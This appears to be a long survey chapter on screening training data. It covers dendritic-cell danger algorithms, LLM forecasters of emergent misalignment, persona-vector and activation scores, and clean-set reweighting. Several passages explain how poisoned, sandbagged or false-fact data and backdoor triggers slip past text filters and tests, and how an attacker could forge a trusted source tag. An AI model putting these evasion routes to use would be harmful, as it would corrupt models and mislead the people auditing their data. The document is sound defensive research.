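Suppose that a computer transfers a file, runs a scanning program that an intruder has installed, and then goes back to transferring the file. The signals might be:

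| Second | Active program | D | S | S + D | D − 2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File transfer | 1 | 4 | 5 | −7 |
| 2 | Scanner | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Scanner | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 to 7, each | File transfer | 1 | 4 | 5 | −7 |

If three cells with limits of 5, 15 and 20 each collect a label every second, the first reaches its limit every second, is replaced each time, and gives the right verdict throughout.

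The second cell reaches 15 after two seconds. Its verdict total is −7 + 10 = 3, so it labels both the file transfer and the scanner "dangerous". Its replacement covers seconds 3 and 4 and makes the same mistake. The next cell covers seconds 5 to 7 and correctly gives "normal".

The third cell labels everything in seconds 1 to 3 "dangerous", and its replacement labels everything in seconds 4 to 7 "normal".

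The scanner has now received six verdicts, all "dangerous", so its score is 1. The file transfer has received 15, of which three were "dangerous", so its score is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 separates them. The file transfer gets a low score only because it kept running when nothing was wrong. If it had run only in second 1, its score would have been 0.67, and the same cut-off would have flagged it as dangerous.

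The result also depends on each cell's limit. A cell with a limit of 45 would cover all seven seconds and have a verdict total of −15. It would classify the scanner as normal because the attack was short compared with the window.

### Detecting a port scan

*Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection* (Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin, 2010) tested the algorithm on a real network scan, which intruders often run before an attack to see which addresses have a computer behind them. The researchers logged in to a computer remotely, scanned 1,000 addresses, waited 30 seconds and then transferred a file. They used error messages for addresses that didn't respond as the PAMP, the number of packets sent per second as the danger signal, and a steady sending rate as the safe signal.

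They ran each version of the experiment ten times. The average scores were:

| Program | Danger and safe signals only | With PAMPs and a heavier weight on safe signals |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| File transfer | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Command shell used to start the scan | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The algorithm clearly distinguished the scanner from normal programs. Weighting safe signals more heavily lowered the normal programs' scores without much effect on the scanner's. But the researchers had chosen signals to suit this kind of attack, and the scan and the file transfer ran at different times, which made it easier to tell which was responsible.

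An earlier test by Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer shows how much the timing matters. They used 700 medical records, 240 of one class and 460 of another. When the algorithm received all of the first class and then all of the second, it misclassified only four records, all close to the switch, where a single cell could contain records of both classes. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the correct labels to construct the danger signal.

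Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin repeated the test with new software and varied the order:

| Order of the records | Errors out of 700 |
|---|---|
| One switch between classes | 57 |
| Two switches | 133 |
| Two switches, each record sampled once instead of ten times | 4 |
| Random | 349 |

When the records were in random order, the algorithm made more than the 240 errors that a program would make by putting every record in the larger class. Each cell contained records from both classes, so its verdict was almost useless for classifying any one record. This is a serious problem for training data, which developers normally shuffle.

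### Who chooses the signals?

The algorithm has no training phase, so it doesn't need a clean sample of normal behaviour. *Sensing Danger* (Aickelin and Greensmith, 2008) counts this as an advantage because such a sample is hard to collect. But the algorithm needs an expert to decide which measurements indicate danger and which indicate safety.

They also describe a related algorithm that learns its signals from a sample of normal behaviour. In a test with attacks on a file server, it had a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 15%. Learning the signals saves the expert some work, but it again requires the reference set that danger theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

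Danger signals may still cause fewer false alarms than negative selection. Widhalm and colleagues describe a comparison on faulty wind turbine sensors in which the two methods found faults about equally well, but negative selection raised more false alarms. They also note that the dendritic cell algorithm has had fairly high false alarm rates in some other applications.

### Is "danger" well defined?

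The biological theory has a similar difficulty. Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, point out that Matzinger and colleagues used "danger", "damage", "stress" and "injury" interchangeably. This matters in cases such as pollen allergy, because pollen does no harm by itself. A defender of the theory might say that the immune system wrongly perceives pollen as dangerous, but this explanation is circular if the only evidence for the perception is the immune response.

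Pradeu and Cooper think the theory is clearer and easier to test if it refers only to damage. It then faces other objections:

- Some microbial molecules provoke a response without any damage.
- The immune system itself damages tissue, so damage found alongside a response may be an effect of it. If damage always caused a response and a response always caused damage, the cycle would never end.
- Matzinger first argued that tumours provoke no response because they are healthy, growing cells. Later experiments showed that the immune system does respond to tumours and eliminates many of them.
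- Matzinger attributed the rejection of transplants to damage from surgery. But patients don't reject their own tissue when a surgeon moves it from one part of the body to another.

The theory can accommodate the tumour result if tumours do send out danger signals. Pradeu and Cooper object that a concept this flexible can explain almost any result after the fact. But they credit the theory with a testable criterion for what triggers an immune response, and with explaining responses to the body's own cells.

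In *The danger theory in view of the injury hypothesis*, Land and Messmer (2012) replied with evidence from kidney transplants. Blood returning to a transplanted kidney causes a burst of chemical damage. In a clinical trial, a single dose of an enzyme that limits this damage reduced both early and long-term rejection. This is good evidence that damage contributes to rejection, but it doesn't show that damage is necessary or settle what counts as danger.

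Pradeu and other immunologists have since developed a rival explanation, the *discontinuity theory*. They propose that the immune system responds to abrupt changes in the molecules its cells encounter, and gets used to whatever is constant or changes slowly. Under this theory, the immune system tolerates gut bacteria because they are always there, and a slow-growing tumour may escape because it never causes a sudden change. The theory replaces the problem of defining danger with that of defining "abrupt". A detector based on it would be vulnerable to gradual attacks like Boiling Frog.

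Immunologists have not settled on one of these theories. Duhamel and Salzet (2025), in *Self or nonself*, conclude that the distinction between self and non-self is still useful, for instance in matching organ donors to patients, but can't explain immunity by itself, since fetal cells can survive in a mother's blood for decades and a significant part of human DNA came from viruses. The immune response also depends on context, including danger, resident microbes and past infections. Duhamel and Salzet say that the danger model weakened the older theory's dominance, but that not all of the danger model's details are generally accepted.

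The algorithm could still be useful even if the biology behind it is wrong. But engineers who use danger signals have to define what counts as damage and distinguish its causes from its effects.

### A linear classifier with fixed weights

Computer scientists have separately objected that the algorithm's decision rule is too simple. In the deterministic version, a cell's output depends on whether its total of D − 2S is above zero. On a graph of danger against safety, this rule draws a straight line and classifies everything on one side as dangerous. Stibor, Oates and colleagues showed in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (2009) that the algorithm's signal processing amounts to a collection of such *linear classifiers*. They concluded that the algorithm was of very limited use for more complex problems.

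For example, heavy network traffic might be suspicious only when nobody is using the computer, and a complete lack of traffic only when someone is. No straight line on a plot of traffic against user activity separates the normal cases from the suspicious ones. An expert could first combine the two measurements into a better signal, but then the expert would have done the difficult part instead of the algorithm.

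The weights are also fixed, so the algorithm can't learn a better line from examples. Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues (2013), in *Quiet in Class*, tested whether its other features make up for this. They generated 100 datasets in which a system switched between normal and abnormal states, with different amounts of overlap between the two. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, which learns the best straight boundary from labelled examples. From worst to best, the results were:

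1. the support vector machine, judging each moment separately;
2. the dendritic cell algorithm;
3. the support vector machine, with its judgements combined over windows of varying length, as in the dendritic cell algorithm;
4. the support vector machine, with its judgements combined over windows of fixed length.

Combining evidence over time helped, and it probably explains why the algorithm beat the first version of the support vector machine. But a learned boundary and a simple fixed window did better than the algorithm. Gu and colleagues worried that replacing the algorithm's parts with better standard ones would leave nothing of the original. They didn't test how well the algorithm identifies the item responsible for an anomaly, which is the ability most relevant to screening. The artificial data also stayed in each state for long periods, which favours any method that combines evidence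 over time.

### Damage signals during training

Widhalm and colleagues list uses of danger theory only in computer networks, sensor networks and other machinery. The closest to screening training data is a proposal for cleaning environmental sensor data, which looks for missing values and faulty measurements. Their review doesn't cover language models or data poisoning, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tried danger theory there. We can therefore only infer from the experiments above how well the idea would work on a training corpus.

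In this analogy, the model would be the body and the training examples would be the antigens. A danger signal could be a drop in the model's score on held-out tests, or a rise in unsafe answers, after it trains on recent batches. Stable scores would be a safe signal. Each simulated cell would cover a stretch of training, and the algorithm would rate each example by the share of stretches containing it in which the model got worse.

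This could suit the data behind emergent misalignment, whose harm is easier to see in the trained model than in any single example. Suppose a developer buys fine-tuning data from ten suppliers, trains on one supplier's data at a time and tests the model after each. If unsafe answers rise sharply after the sixth, the developer can check that supplier's data and go back to the copy of the model saved before training on it, without having to know in advance what a bad example looks like.

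Pretraining is much harder, because the developer shuffles the data and each batch contains documents from many sources. If each batch contained 1,000 documents, the 250 poisoned documents among 260 million would fall into about 250 different batches. Even a danger signal that went off for exactly those batches would flag 250,000 documents, 99.9% of them clean.

Repetition would help, as it helps the immune system stop attacking harmless antigens. If the developer trained a second model on the same documents in a different random order, a clean document would have only about a 0.1% chance of sharing a batch with poison again. About 240 clean documents would be suspected both times, along with all 250 poisoned ones. But the developer would have to train a large model twice. Scoring websites instead of documents would provide more repetition, since each site contributes many pages, but it would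 miss an attacker who spreads the poison over many sites.

The perfect signal is also unrealistic. Testing a model after each of 260,000 batches would take a lot of compute. If the developer tested it every 1,000 batches, about 62% of the intervals between tests would contain at least one poisoned document, so the method would mark most of the corpus as suspect. One document is also unlikely to change a test score by more than the ordinary variation from batch to batch.

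Delay is another difficulty. An attack can need a minimum number of poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so damage might appear only after the model had seen many of them. The algorithm would then link the damage to documents in the latest batches, while the earlier poisoned ones would already have appeared in stretches that looked safe. Wan and colleagues found a similar lag when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

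A backdoor may do no detectable damage during testing, because the developer's tests won't contain the trigger. Similarly, under Matzinger's theory, the immune system would tolerate an infection that harms no cells until much later. Planted opinions can also go undetected if the developer doesn't think to test for them.

Good data can also cause temporary damage. A model that starts to train on a new language may get slightly worse at English for a while, and medical texts may make it more willing to discuss poisons. Aickelin and Cayzer noted the same problem in transplant surgery, where the surgeon's cut causes damage but shouldn't provoke an attack on the transplant. They also warned that the response to danger shouldn't produce danger signals. Deleting suspicious data may lower the model's scores, and a developer could then mistake the drop for further evidence of poisoning.

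A danger-based detector treats an example as normal if nothing bad tends to happen around the time it appears. It doesn't need a reference set of clean training examples, but somebody still has to decide in advance what counts as harm by choosing the signals and tests. The detector fails when the harm is delayed, too small to measure or hidden behind a trigger, and when harmful examples always appear among harmless ones. A language model that reads a document and judges its content could, in principle, flag it before it does any damage.

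## Language models asked to judge training data

A reviewer can reject a document only if something in it looks wrong. This makes it hard to catch emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly flawed data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues later produced the effect in other ways, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of example answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

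*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. Models did not become misaligned in this way when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that came with a harmless educational reason for writing it. A filter that looked only for security holes would therefore treat a harmful dataset and a harmless one alike.

The effect also depends on the model and how long it is trained. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Measured rates also vary with the choice of judge, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. So to judge whether a dataset is dangerous, a reviewer has to predict how a particular model will generalise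 from it.

### Forecasting what a dataset will do

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of prediction. It has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure mode more common.

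Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one kind of failure in one subject. In one, the assistant praises business plans with obvious flaws. In another, it gives deliberately poor help with programming (*sandbagging*). One language model wrote the answers, and another checked that each one contained the failure and that a safety reviewer would not flag it. Six more datasets contain accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two public collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and most have bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

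To find the correct forecasts, Chen and colleagues tested the models before and after fine-tuning them. They used 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, each with one misaligned option, and asked every question 20 times. A failure mode counts as emerged if the model picks the misaligned option significantly more often after training and the increase is larger than the same model's drift after training on the factual datasets.

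The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which the trained forecasters had seen. The failure mode emerged in 95 of its 426 questions. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting its own change | 0.448 |
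| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 |
| The failure mode's usual rate, ignoring the dataset | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models changed after the same training | 0.72–0.76 |
| Four signals combined | 0.801 |

The prompted models each received 100 examples from the dataset, and all of them did worse than a forecaster that ignored the dataset and predicted from how often each failure mode usually emerges.

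The top row shows the closest test of self-screening, because the models judged the data they were about to be trained on. They did slightly worse than chance. Chen and colleagues point out that these models were weaker than the frontier models, so they may be poor forecasters in general, not just about themselves. Even so, the result gives a trainer no reason to rely on a model's prediction of how the data will change it.

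### The four signals

The best forecaster splits the problem into parts:

1. The *base rate*, α, is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, which used weaker models and other datasets.
2. *Coherence*, γ, comes from reading the data. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. Another model then scores, from 0 to 100, how consistently and deliberately the data teaches the failure mode in question.
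3. *Spillover*, B, is the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any failure mode. Datasets that cause one kind of misbehaviour usually cause several, and this score had a correlation of 0.79 with the number that emerged.
4. *Susceptibility*, b, is how often the target model already picks the misaligned option before training.

A logistic regression combines them into a probability *p*:

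log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, *p* is about 12%. If the dataset is one standard deviation above average on both coherence and spillover, *p* is about 48%. The minus sign before γ is an artefact, not evidence that coherent corruption is safer. B is the largest of the γ scores, so B and γ are almost duplicates, and the regression splits their joint effect arbitrarily. Leaving γ out made no real difference to the forecasts.

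Reading the data does help, since AUROC fell to 0.736 without the two signals that depend on it. It helps more when comparing datasets on a single failure mode, where it raised the score from 0.70 to about 0.80. The base rate is useless for that comparison because it is the same for every dataset.

The regression's main benefit was more accurate probabilities. When Chen and colleagues gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, it ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its average squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. Always answering 22%, the share of cases where the failure emerged, would have given an error of about 0.173.

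Three of the four signals don't depend on which model will be trained. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a small correction for the model. The models that read the data are also different from the one being trained, so the forecaster's success is little evidence of whether a model can screen its own training data.

### From whole datasets to single examples

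A trainer who learns that a dataset is risky still has to find the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues mixed 500 factual answers with 250 pieces of sycophantic business advice and 250 sandbagged programming answers, then asked a language model to flag the bad ones. The model caught 2% of the sandbagged answers without the forecaster's findings and 21% with them.

Some of that gap came from the instructions, which described flattery and overconfidence in more detail than laziness. Neutral wording raised the 2% figure to 9%. Even the best version missed about 200 of the 250 sandbagged answers, which are deliberately mediocre and can look just like honest ones. The forecaster's findings helped uncover bad examples that both OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data and the unaided classifier had missed. But half the examples were bad, so this test is weak evidence about datasets where corruption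 is rare.

The researchers then tried the method on 1,000 real conversations from UltraChat, all of which had passed content moderation. The program forecasts which failure modes will emerge, removes the examples that show them, and repeats until no forecast is above its usual level for harmless data. It removed 244 conversations. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned choices, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes:

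| Model | All the data | After filtering | After removing 244 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped all three models, but on GPT-4.1 random deletion helped more. The effects were also small. Chen and colleagues regard a shift of about half a percentage point on one failure mode as too small to matter for behaviour, and only the improvement on Qwen3.5-4B is clearly larger than that. Random deletion doubled the harm on that model for no obvious reason, so part of the pattern may be chance variation between training runs. Filtering worked better when more of the data was corrupted. With sycophantic advice making up 10% of the data, it reduced the harm by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

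The benefit of filtering was unclear in open conversation. The researchers used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model holds a long conversation with the model under test and another rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two averages are too close to tell apart. In conversations of at most 10 turns instead of 30, filtering showed no benefit.

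### Judging examples one at a time

A judge given single examples, with no summary of the dataset, has even less information. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. They ran each of three anomaly detectors on the instructions, the responses and the two together, and asked a language model to judge each instruction-response pair for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities.

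Five of the ten configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best, an anomaly detector that used only the responses, caught 39% of them, and 37% of its flags were correct. The language model caught 4%, and only 1.7% of its flags were correct. Since about 1.9% of the examples were poisoned, flagging at random would have been about as precise. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary mathematics questions and answers, so they showed none of the bad qualities on the language model's list.

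*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Reading activations instead of text

Another approach is to measure how the model represents an example, rather than rely on what a reader would say about it. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed doing this with *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. To find one, they took the model's average activations under a system prompt designed to elicit the trait and subtracted the average under a prompt designed to elicit its opposite.

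The *projection* of an answer is how far its representation lies along that direction. Suppose representations had only two numbers and the trait direction was (0.6, 0.8). A dataset answer at (2, 1) would have a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the model's own answer to the same question was at (1, 0.5), its projection would be 1. The difference of 1 is an estimate of how far training on the dataset's answer would pull the model towards the trait. This estimate takes much less computation than an influence score because it needs no gradients.

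Runjin Chen and colleagues found that the shift along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much the trained model showed the corresponding trait. They therefore suggested projecting a dataset onto the vectors before training to check whether it looked suspicious.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, applied a similar score to real instruction data. Their problem was that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and used the difference between the average activations as a *compliance* direction, *v*. Each training example then gets the score

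(h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where h(y′) is the average representation of the answer in the dataset and h(y) is that of the model's own answer. To save time, they estimated h(y) from the end of the question instead of generating an answer.

They compared this with Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Each method picked the 1,000 examples it rated safest from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each selection. They then counted how many requests from a set of harmful ones the model answered:

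| Training data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 13% |
| 1,000 random examples | 37% |
| 1,000 rated safest by Llama Guard | 67% |
| 1,000 rated safest by compliance score | 2% |

The text classifier's choice was worse than a random one. This is evidence that activations can carry information about training effects that a safety classifier misses, at least when the harm comes from harmless-looking text.

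The method is less impressive, however, when a trainer wants to keep most of the data, as trainers usually do. Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 Dolly examples. Llama3-8B trained on the rest answered 60% of the harmful requests, compared with 79% without filtering. On Alpaca, a similar dataset, filtering lowered the rate for Llama3.1-8B from 62% to 33%, but the rate had been 11% before fine-tuning. The influence is spread over the whole dataset, so no small set of examples accounts for it. High scores also tended to go to long answers to open-ended questions. Many of these are presumably good answers that nobody would call corrupted, and deleting them removes useful training data.

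### What a trait direction misses

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested persona vectors on data that teaches a false fact with no harmful content. For each of 12 recent events, they generated two datasets that asserted the same false outcome, one by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and the other by describing a world in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the first kind of dataset made Qwen3.6-27B more misaligned.

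Text filters flagged almost none of either kind of false data. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to score harm, flagged at most 1.2%. They flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Persona vectors did better, since both kinds of false data scored higher than matching true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two kinds scored about the same as each other, so the vectors detected that the data was false but not how much harm it would do.

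A model's own beliefs may be a better guide. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also fine-tuned models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They estimated a model's belief in the wrong answers by comparing the probabilities it gave to the wrong and correct answers before fine-tuning. The lower this estimated belief, the more misaligned the model became, with a correlation above 0.8 in every subject. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% for mildly wrong training data to over 60% for the most wrong.

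A trainer could turn this into a screen by flagging whatever the model strongly disbelieves. That would be fully self-screening and need no list of traits. But a model trained last year will also disbelieve true news, so the screen would flag genuine updates along with falsehoods. Disbelief in the fact also couldn't have separated the two kinds of false dataset, because both taught the same fact to the same model. The harm there tracked how much the model still believed the truth after training, which a trainer can't measure in advance.

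Misalignment may also not have a single direction. Earlier work had found that models misaligned by different datasets shifted in nearly the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for bad medical and financial advice, whose directions had an average similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned. These directions came from models that had already been fine-tuned, so the result is only indirect evidence about persona vectors, but it suggests that a screen built around one kind of bad data could miss another.

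Li and colleagues also found a pattern that doesn't depend on a trait. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to questions whose representations in the original model were closer to the average of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. This could help a trainer decide which questions to test, but it can't show whether the data is harmful.

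### Searching without naming the trait

Both the forecaster and persona vectors start from a list of things to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead derived the list from the data. They studied preference data, which pairs an answer the model should prefer with one it should reject. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks representations into many separate features, to find which concepts were significantly more common in the preferred answers or in the rejected ones. In a widely used public dataset from the Dolci family, this revealed that training would weaken the model's resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to bypass its safety training.

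Nobody had to suspect that problem beforehand, but the method only lists differences, and somebody still has to decide which of them are bad. Unwanted concepts also aren't always easy to remove once found. When Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the data, deleting the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for traits spread throughout an answer. Steering the model's activations during training worked more consistently.

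*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the effect of a dataset without training on it. The method averages the dataset's representations in the original model, then adds that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the answers get worse, the data may be harmful. The method doesn't need an outside reader to judge the data, but somebody still has to choose the questions. Chen and colleagues note that the method requires access to a model's internals, which companies do not offer for most of their commercial models.

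A language model that reads training data flags an example only if it contains something that the model's own training or instructions have taught it to call bad, so it misses harm that isn't visible in the wording. When a persona vector is used instead, an answer counts as normal if it lies no further along the chosen trait's direction than a comparison answer does. That standard comes partly from the model and partly from whoever chose the trait, and the method misses harm that lies in a direction nobody measured. Both methods usually judge an example by its content, but a model in training could also learn from experience which sources to rely on.

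## Learning which training data to trust

A trainer can make the model learn less from suspicious examples instead of removing them. The training program can calculate a weight for each example by comparing it with a small clean set. Ordinary training can have a similar effect without these weights if the model starts to learn more from sources that have proved reliable.

### Weights from a clean set

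Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, describe a conflict between two common uses of loss. It makes sense to favour examples with low loss if some labels are wrong, but examples with high loss if some classes are rare, because the network does worst on those classes. Many datasets have both problems. Ren and colleagues argue that training on such data is ill-defined without a clean, balanced set of examples to define good performance.

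The best weights are then the ones that lead to the lowest loss on the clean set after training. Finding them exactly would take far too many training runs, so the method looks only one step ahead. For each batch, the training program:

1. computes the gradient of each training example, gᵢ, and the average gradient of the clean examples, g_clean;
2. calculates gᵢ · g_clean, which estimates how much a small step on that example would lower the clean loss;
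3. replaces any negative result with zero;
4. divides the results by their total, so that the weights add up to 1;
5. updates the network using the weighted examples.

The result of step 2 is the example's influence on a clean reference set, without the Hessian and recalculated at every step.

Suppose a network has only two parameters and the clean gradient is (2, 1). A batch of four examples might give:

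| Example | Gradient | Product with (2, 1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, correct label | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Less typical, correct label | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong label | (−2, −1) | −5 | 0 |
| Correct label, but unlike anything in the clean set | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |

The plain average of the four gradients is (0.25, −0.5). Its dot product with the clean gradient is 0, so an ordinary training step would hardly change the clean loss. The weighted gradient is (1.6, 0.2), and its dot product with the clean gradient is 3.4, so the weighted step lowers the clean loss.

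The last row shows that the method can lose correct examples. Ren and colleagues worked out that, in a simple network, an example gets a high weight only if its representations resemble those of the clean examples and its gradients point the same way as theirs. A correct example about a subject missing from the clean set may therefore get almost no weight. The method may also give a high weight to a planted photograph of a cat in a hat, because the photograph helps the network recognise cats.

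### Results with wrong labels

Ren and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one set of tests, they spread the wrong labels over all classes and used 1,000 clean images. In the other, all the wrong labels named a single class, and the clean set had only ten images per class. Accuracy on test images was:

| Method | CIFAR-10, errors spread out | CIFAR-100, errors spread out | CIFAR-10, errors in one class | CIFAR-100, errors in one class |
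|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Clean images only | 46.6% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the clean images | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

When the errors were spread across classes, random weights came within a percentage point of the learned weights on CIFAR-10, even though they contain no information about which labels are wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights make it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. The tests with errors in one class are better evidence for the method, because random weights did much worse there. But stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same clean images reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, only 1.5 points below the learned weights.

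The clean set can be very small. With 40% of CIFAR-10 mislabelled as one class, reducing the clean set to 15 images in total lowered accuracy by only about 2%, and increasing it beyond 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning needed around 1,000 clean images to reach similar accuracy.

The method also worked on rare examples, which small-loss selection tends to discard. Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s using 200 times as many 9s as 4s. The error rate rose by only about 2% because the ten clean images were balanced between the two digits and so included the rare 4s.

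The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training and does slightly worse when all the labels are correct. These experiments covered wrong labels and rare classes but not deliberate attacks.

### Clean sets for language models

Researchers have since used learned weights to choose fine-tuning data for language models. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, started with 100,000 answers to patients' questions. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 28% of them as relatively safe. It also rewrote 25,000 answers for the clean set, and clinicians reviewed the rewrites. The researchers learned a weight for each of another 25,000 examples, including 5,000 original answers with high risk scores, and kept the examples with the highest weights.

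They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the clean set, the selected examples and 50,000 unscreened ones. Compared with the best competing selection method, this raised the rate of safe answers by 4.6 percentage points for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen. This is a useful gain, but the clean set was as large as the set it helped to screen, and few developers could pay clinicians to review half their data.

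The weights can also be hard to use for ranking. In a test on other data, an earlier method gave 42% of the total weight to 5% of the examples, so the remaining weights were too small to compare reliably. Shi and colleagues added a penalty for uneven weights, which reduced that share to 13%. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) notes that a low weight on a bad answer also discards a good question, and proposes keeping the question and choosing among newly generated answers.

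A narrower goal needs a smaller clean set. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) uses 100 harmful requests, each paired with a safe refusal, to find instruction data that makes a model more harmful. A small network that predicts the weights could also score new examples, but switching two existing methods to such a network, with no other change, made them worse at finding harmful data, by 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points on average.

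### Tags that predict reliability

A model might also learn which sources to trust without a program to set the weights. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias, such as "xyz".

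Some of the training examples were definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag. The tags were random strings of six characters, so the model could not know beforehand what they meant. Fine-tuning had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and, as separate examples, on questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named, so "What did xyz do?" had the answer "Queen". If it had the unreliable tag, the answers never fitted that person.
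2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases for new people, some with each tag. This stage included no questions, so only the tag indicated whether to believe a definition.

The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. The model's answers fitted the named person more often when the definition had the reliable tag. In the first stage, the model had learned how much to learn from definitions with each tag in the second stage, which the researchers call *implicit meta-learning*. They describe the difference as "small but significant", and it appeared consistently over 20 runs. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

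The training loss was almost identical for definitions with either tag, so a filter based on loss would not have separated them, even though the model absorbed one kind more than the other.

### When a trusted tag is wrong

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested tags that were sometimes wrong. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the questions and answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model gave more weight to the tag than to the fit. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false ones.

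An attacker could exploit this by copying the tag, or by running an honest source for long enough to earn trust and then adding a few lies. The attacker may not even need to earn trust. In one test, the model learned names better from definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than from definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. The model may have mainly learned to distrust the unreliable tag, in which case an attacker would only need a new tag. However, the reliable tag did better than the new one when the researchers combined the two stages.

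The effect also depends on details unrelated to reliability. It disappeared when the name came before the alias, probably because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Among Pythia models, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Weaker versions appeared in a small model trained from scratch on a number task, and the effect also appeared in an image classifier, so it doesn't seem specific to one model, though all the datasets were artificial.

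### Why training might have this effect

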